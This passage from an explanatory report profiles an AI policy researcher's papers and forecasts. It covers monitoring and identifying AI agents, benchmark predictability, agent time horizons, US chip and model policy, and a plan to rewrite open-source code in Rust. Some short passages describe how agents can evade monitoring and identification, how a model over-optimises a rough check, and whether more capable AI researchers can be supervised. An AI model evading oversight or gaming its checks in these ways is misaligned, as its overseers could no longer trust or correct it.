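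Monitoring agents could seriously harm privacy. If people hand much of their work and private business to agents, watching the agents amounts to watching the people. A handful of companies also provide most of the computing power, so if they monitored all their customers, they would monitor much of society. If websites accepted only agents from approved companies, those companies would gain power over everyone who needed an agent. The authors suggested collecting more data only where the risk was higher, limiting who could see it, and starting with voluntary standards. They also wanted free tools for adding identifiers to agents that people ran themselves.

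The main weakness of these measures is that the people most worth watching have the strongest reasons to avoid them. They can run agents on their own machines, and an agent can use a website as a person would without identifying itself. Bradley and his co-authors discussed both problems and did not recommend adopting the measures immediately. The measures are better suited to accidents and ordinary business use than to determined criminals.

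Monitoring is the measure most clearly in use; Anthropic, for example, screens requests. Logging was already common in software for building agents when the paper appeared. Identifiers have reached at least the design stage. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes a system that would let a business look up any agent's identity, owner and past tasks, and pause it. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a broad survey by other researchers, recommends all three measures. But *Governing AI Agents* (2025) found that visibility into agents was still limited, partly because they act too fast and in too many places for traditional monitoring.

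### Why test scores are hard to predict

Governments and companies would like to know what a model will be able to do before anyone spends the money to train it. Models get steadily better at predicting text as developers use more computing power, so governments and companies can already forecast that improvement quite well. Scores on particular tests are much less regular. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) try to explain why. Bradley was the seventh of nine authors and again gave Cambridge as his affiliation. The machine-learning conference ICML published the paper in 2025.

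The team studied multiple-choice tests, where it is possible to follow the calculation from start to finish:

1. The model gives the correct answer a log likelihood, which is the logarithm of its probability. At this stage the model is choosing from everything it could write, not just the options in the question.
2. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself.
3. Dividing that by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share among them.
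4. If the correct answer has the largest share, the model scores 1 on the question. Otherwise it scores 0. Accuracy is the average over all the questions.

The wrong answers affect only the last two steps. The table shows how, using made-up numbers for one question and three models of increasing size. The rest of each model's probability goes to text that is not among the options.

| Model | Correct answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Correct answer's share | Score |
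|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 40% | 1 |
| Medium | 8% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 40% | 0 |
| Large | 16% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 40% | 1 |

The probability of the correct answer rises smoothly, doubling each time, and its share among the options stays at 40%. But the score goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, because the medium model puts most of its remaining probability on a single wrong answer. Someone who knew only the first column could not have predicted the change in score.

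Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on five families of models: Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE, LLM360 and Pythia, which Bradley had helped study. They used twelve well-known benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and ARC, a set of science questions. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results followed the computing power used to train them.

On the harder part of ARC, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions using the log likelihood. Comparing the correct answer with the other options reduced that share to 40%, and converting the results to right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The Brier score, a smoother measure that gives partial credit for probability, did not solve the problem because it also depends on the wrong answers.

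The team explained that these ups and downs need not cancel out over a large test. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes nothing on some questions and flips the result on others, depending on how close each wrong answer was to being the model's choice. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of every option on every question separately. The team saw some hope in the tendency of the probabilities of right and wrong answers to rise together, but for the same probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones could differ by several orders of magnitude. They left the forecasting itself to future work.

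Schaeffer and colleagues also cite more optimistic research. One team found clearer trends by combining dozens of tests, and another could predict abilities once a model's general error had fallen below a certain level. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from looking at one test at a time.

The team's largest model also had just 13 billion parameters, and the explanation applies only to multiple-choice tests. A government would need a different method to forecast an AI agent's ability to break into a computer network, because that task has no fixed list of wrong answers to compare with the right one.

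## What has he argued since leaving government?

In January 2025, about three months after leaving the AI Safety Institute, Bradley started AI Pathways, a blog where he makes forecasts about AI. He wanted to make the future of AI "more publicly legible", because he thought the public knew much less about what was coming than insiders did. His essays also give advice, since he thinks people can still shape what happens, and it is sometimes hard to tell the advice from the forecasts.

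### What drives AI progress

Bradley set out his view of the technology in AI Pathways' *Glimpses of AI Progress* in March 2025. Every few years, companies train a much bigger model. In between, they improve their models with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. A model attempts many problems, and training reinforces the attempts that end in the right answer. The model learns to test an idea, notice a mistake and go back, without anyone showing it how to reason. Bradley pointed out that r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reasons in much the same way when a user asks it for a story, although DeepSeek clearly had not used this kind of training for stories.

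Most work has no answer that a program can check, but Bradley thought rough checks would often be good enough. Developers could score legal writing with a mixture of specialised models and simple rules, or build practice versions of the few apps where office workers spend their day. But he warned that a model trained too hard on a rough check can get worse at the real job, and that a language model usually fails as a judge when it has nothing to ground its ratings. He had run into this problem in his own 2023 experiments.

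He summed up the pattern as "the model does the eval". Once people can measure a skill, developers can train for it. He expected models to become good at almost anything people can specify, and to stay weaker at things like writing fiction at the level of the top 0.1% of authors.

The other main idea is distillation, in which developers use a large model to produce training data and rewards for a smaller, cheaper one. A junior bank analyst's work stays about as difficult from year to year, so cheap models should eventually be able to do it, even if the most expensive ones are by then used for much harder work. Bradley concluded that advanced AI would spread widely, and that building a system able to replace a remote worker would not cost very much by 2030. By 2025 he considered the spread of capable models close to inevitable, whereas the 2023 paper on fine-tuning had treated it as a danger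 to study and slow down.

### Agents, and how his forecasts turned out

Bradley expected AI agents to affect the economy much more than chatbots. He measured agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the longest tasks an agent can reliably finish alone. In March 2025 he put this at ten minutes for a broad range of tasks, with an 80% success rate, and at thirty minutes or more for software. He expected it to reach 8 to 12 hours by mid-2026 and a full day by 2027. He based these forecasts on dozens of conversations with researchers at AI companies and on unpublished work by METR, a group that measures time horizons.

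This bold forecast required the time horizon to double every three to four months, even starting from thirty minutes. METR's trend was a doubling about every seven months, the "7-month rule" in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* At that pace, agents would have reached only a little over two hours by mid-2026. By late 2026, the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bradley was right to expect faster progress in software, but it is less clear whether he was right about office work in general, partly because he did not specify which success rate his forecast assumed.

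He also thought that leading companies would have prototypes of a fully automated AI researcher by the end of 2025. This prediction is hard to check because he did not define what would count as a prototype and, as he noted, companies keep the speed of their automated research secret. He suggested that they report some figures to the White House's science office.

Bradley argued that research teams usually have more ideas than computing power to test them, so an automated researcher's ideas would help only if they were better than the staff's. He thought this unlikely at first. The system could help more with engineering, for example by writing faster code for chips, but that might speed up research only once, without starting a cycle in which each improvement makes the next one easier.

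Bradley was more optimistic than some safety researchers, who worry that nobody could supervise an AI researcher more capable than themselves. He argued that models give better answers when they have more computing power to reason with, so developers could give the supervising model more of it. This should work when the supervisor only needs more time to find a mistake, but the argument is less convincing when the supervisor reliably prefers the wrong thing, as the judge in his 2023 experiments sometimes did.

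Even if agents worked well, there might not be enough chips to run them. Bradley assumed that an agent able to do hour-long office tasks would need a server with eight chips, costing $300,000. He estimated that the NVIDIA H100 chips in the United States could then run about 125,000 agents around the clock, and that OpenAI's planned $500 billion Stargate data centres could run 3.1 million by 2029. If the agent were small enough to run on one chip, the numbers would rise to about 1 million and 25 million.

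He called these figures very loose lower bounds, because one server can handle several requests at once. The Stargate figure still looks odd, since $500 billion buys only about 1.7 million servers at $300,000 each, before any spending on buildings and power. He may have expected servers to get cheaper, but he did not show his calculation. He asked readers for better numbers.

### American AI policy

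Bradley's first essay, *AI Strategy for a New American President* (AI Pathways, 2025), appeared just before Donald Trump returned to office. He argued that competition with China would now shape American policy and that the government would increasingly treat AI as a military technology. He expected companies to sell versions of their models to the armed forces, which would give everyone involved a reason to protect those models from theft.

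He supported stronger security at the leading companies, perhaps with government experts working inside them. Bradley accepted that secrets are worth less when Chinese and open-weight models are only slightly behind, but his intuition was that security would leave the United States with more choices later. Since he also thinks AI will spread anyway, his position is consistent only if the aim of security is to gain time rather than keep a permanent lead. He recognized that officials who wanted tight security might clash with supporters of open-source AI such as David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, and he promised to explain in a later essay how both could get what they wanted.

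He was less enthusiastic about international testing, although he had worked on it in government. He argued that summits like Bletchley, which he says he had "a small hand" in organising, make it politically harder to refuse to cooperate but cannot force a company to do anything. Almost all the leading companies are American and, in his view, have good reason to deal mainly with their own government. He thought most of the newer national safety institutes were symbolic, and asked whether Kenya needed one.

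His policy forecasts have a mixed record. He thought Trump would probably keep and tighten the limits on advanced chip sales to China. But in July 2025, the think tank CNAS (2025) noted that Trump had withdrawn the Biden administration's global chip export rules and begun promoting American AI abroad. By October, Phenomenal World (2025) was describing a reversal of the chip controls, which security experts and officials from Trump's first term condemned in a letter to the commerce secretary.

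Bradley's prediction about controls on the models themselves was more accurate. He wrote that the government might restrict the export of model weights to keep some models inside American data centres. The Commerce Department later went further in a private letter to Anthropic. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the letter also covered people using the model from abroad and foreign nationals inside the United States. The department has since reversed its ban on the model, Anthropic's Fable 5, but Lawfare judged that the episode had already damaged trust among users around the world.

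He also expected government testing to move towards national-security agencies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Executive Order 14409 created a classified assessment of models' cyberattack capabilities in 2026 and assigned its design to a small group of security bodies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* likewise describes a decision-making role for the National Security Agency under an order of 2 June. Bradley also thought the American AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, might move to the Department of Energy, but in May 2026 it was still part of the standards agency NIST.

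His boldest claim was that testing models before release was in decline as a main way of governing AI. He listed outside safety tests, research on jailbreaks and research on what happens inside models as work that would become less useful for policy. The institute he had just left did much of this work. He was right about the administration's early attitude, but by May 2026 Fortune (2026) was reporting that the administration had adopted oversight policies it once rejected. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in testing AI systems, was wary of the change, fearing that evaluations would become a political tool. It was unclear whether CAISI had the money and authority to do the work.

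### British policy and what governments can do

Bradley discussed British policy in an interview with Anastasia Bektimirova of The Entrepreneurs Network. The topics included how Britain could build an advantage in AI and lessons from the AI Safety Institute about state capacity, a government's practical ability to get things done. The Network's announcement lists these topics but doesn't give his answers.

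In January 2025 he wrote about the American institute, which had only a handful of technical staff and had lost at least one recruit from an AI company because of its strict rules on conflicts of interest. He thought this was a bad sign for governments that want to hire leading researchers, because many of the best candidates work, or have worked, for the companies those governments want to test.

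### The Great Refactor

Bradley's most detailed proposal is about cybersecurity. In *The Great Refactor*, published in August 2025, he and Girish Sastry, another AI policy researcher, called for a project to use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code in the programming language Rust before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million. They were worried that AI would help attackers find flaws faster than volunteers could fix them.

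These flaws are memory errors. A program stores each piece of data in its own area of the computer's memory. In the older languages C and C++, programmers must make sure the program never reads or writes outside that area. If they make a mistake, an attacker may be able to read secrets stored nearby, or write instructions there and take control.

The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 shows how this works. An attacker sent a server a short message and claimed it was much longer. The server sent back the message along with whatever came after it in memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The flaw was in OpenSSL, a library that had five core developers, and it affected at least half a million servers.

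Bradley and Sastry cite an estimate that memory errors cause about 70% of the security flaws in C and C++ code. Rust is a memory-safe language, and its compiler rejects most code that could make these errors. Python and Java are also memory-safe and far more popular, so Bradley and Sastry are wrong to call Rust the most used memory-safe language. Rust's advantage over them is that it is fast enough to replace C. But programmers can turn off some of Rust's checks in sections marked "unsafe", so a translation that relied heavily on such sections would gain much less.

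They point to Android, where memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities to 24% in six years. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, while leaving most of the old code alone. The example is therefore good evidence for using Rust but weaker evidence for rewriting old libraries.

Rewriting even a medium-sized C program used to take experts several years. Bradley and Sastry argued that AI could now do the translation, leaving human review as the slowest step. They did not expect the market to pay for it, because each company looks after its own software and nobody is responsible for the libraries they all share. They proposed a focused research organisation, a non-profit with one technical goal and a limited lifespan. They also considered a government team and a project at DARPA, the US defence research agency, which already funds research on translating C into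 Rust. But they thought an independent body could more easily hire good people, raise private money and change its plans as AI improved.

The organisation would start with libraries that much other software depends on, that have few maintainers, and that already have enough tests to show whether a translation works. Good candidates include code that reads files or handles network messages. These criteria may conflict, because a library with few maintainers is also likely to have poor tests.

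### Can anyone check 100 million lines?

Old code often contains strange-looking lines that somebody added after a failure years ago. If no test covers that failure, a translator could remove one and never notice. The danger is greater because Bradley and Sastry wanted AI to improve the code's structure as well as translate it.

They accepted that passing a library's existing tests might not prove that the new version behaves like the old one. They proposed translating in stages and adding more checks. Software would feed many unusual inputs to both versions and look for differences, and experts would review the result. They also relied on the finding that models are often better at spotting mistakes than at avoiding them. These checks should catch many errors, but they cannot try every input and are likely to miss forgotten special cases.

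The budget pays for 43 staff, including 15 Rust engineers to check translations. If those engineers shared 100 million lines of code over five years, each would have to review more than 5,000 lines every working day. Most of the checking would therefore have to be automatic, even though Bradley and Sastry describe expert review as the final safeguard.

### Would it save $2 billion?

Bradley and Sastry estimated that the project would save about $2 billion. They assumed that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average, that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that 70% of flaws are memory errors. They did not give the number of flaws, and the cost table in their PDF does not include it either, but a simple reconstruction recovers it:

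1. If attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws at $4.8 million each, the average flaw causes $24,000 of damage.
2. Adding $3,000 for the fix gives $27,000.
3. Rust prevents only the 70% that are memory errors, so the saving per flaw is $18,900.
4. Dividing $2 billion by $18,900 gives about 106,000 flaws, or roughly one for every thousand lines.

The result depends heavily on that last number, as the table shows. It keeps the other assumptions the same.

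| Lines of code per flaw | Flaws in 100 million lines | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | $1.89 billion |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | $189 million |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | $94.5 million |

The project would roughly break even at one flaw per 19,000 lines, so it could still be worthwhile if the implied number of flaws were much too high. The average cost might also be too low for such widely used libraries. Bradley and Sastry put the cost of cleaning up after Heartbleed at $500 million or more, a quarter of the projected saving.

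However, the estimate assumes that everyone switches to the new code and that translation adds no new flaws, and neither is likely. Hospitals, power companies and other operators of critical systems often run old software for fear of breaking something, and Bradley and Sastry acknowledged that their project would not solve this. They also expected attackers to turn to other methods, such as tricking employees, which would reduce the savings.

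### Getting people to use the new code

The existing maintainers would have to look after the translated libraries, and many of them do not know Rust. The plan was to involve them early and give them documentation and AI tools to help them switch. The budget included five people for this work and $10 million in grants to open-source maintainers. The organisation would also try to persuade Linux distributors to include the new libraries, and the government could favour memory-safe programs when buying software. Bradley and Sastry wanted to judge the project by how many people used the new libraries and whether security improved, as well as by the number of translations.

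The full budget is $98.15 million over five years, of which $69.9 million is for staff and only $5 million for AI services. The proposal is inconsistent about who should pay. In its summary, the US government would provide $100 million, but in its detailed recommendations the government would provide $50–75 million and technology companies would provide 30–40% of the total. The timetable is also tight, since an organisation that started in 2026 would still be spending its five-year budget after the 2030 deadline.

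On its web page for *The Great Refactor* (2025), the think tank Institute for Progress invites people who want to build the project to get in touch. It does not name a funder or anyone leading the work.
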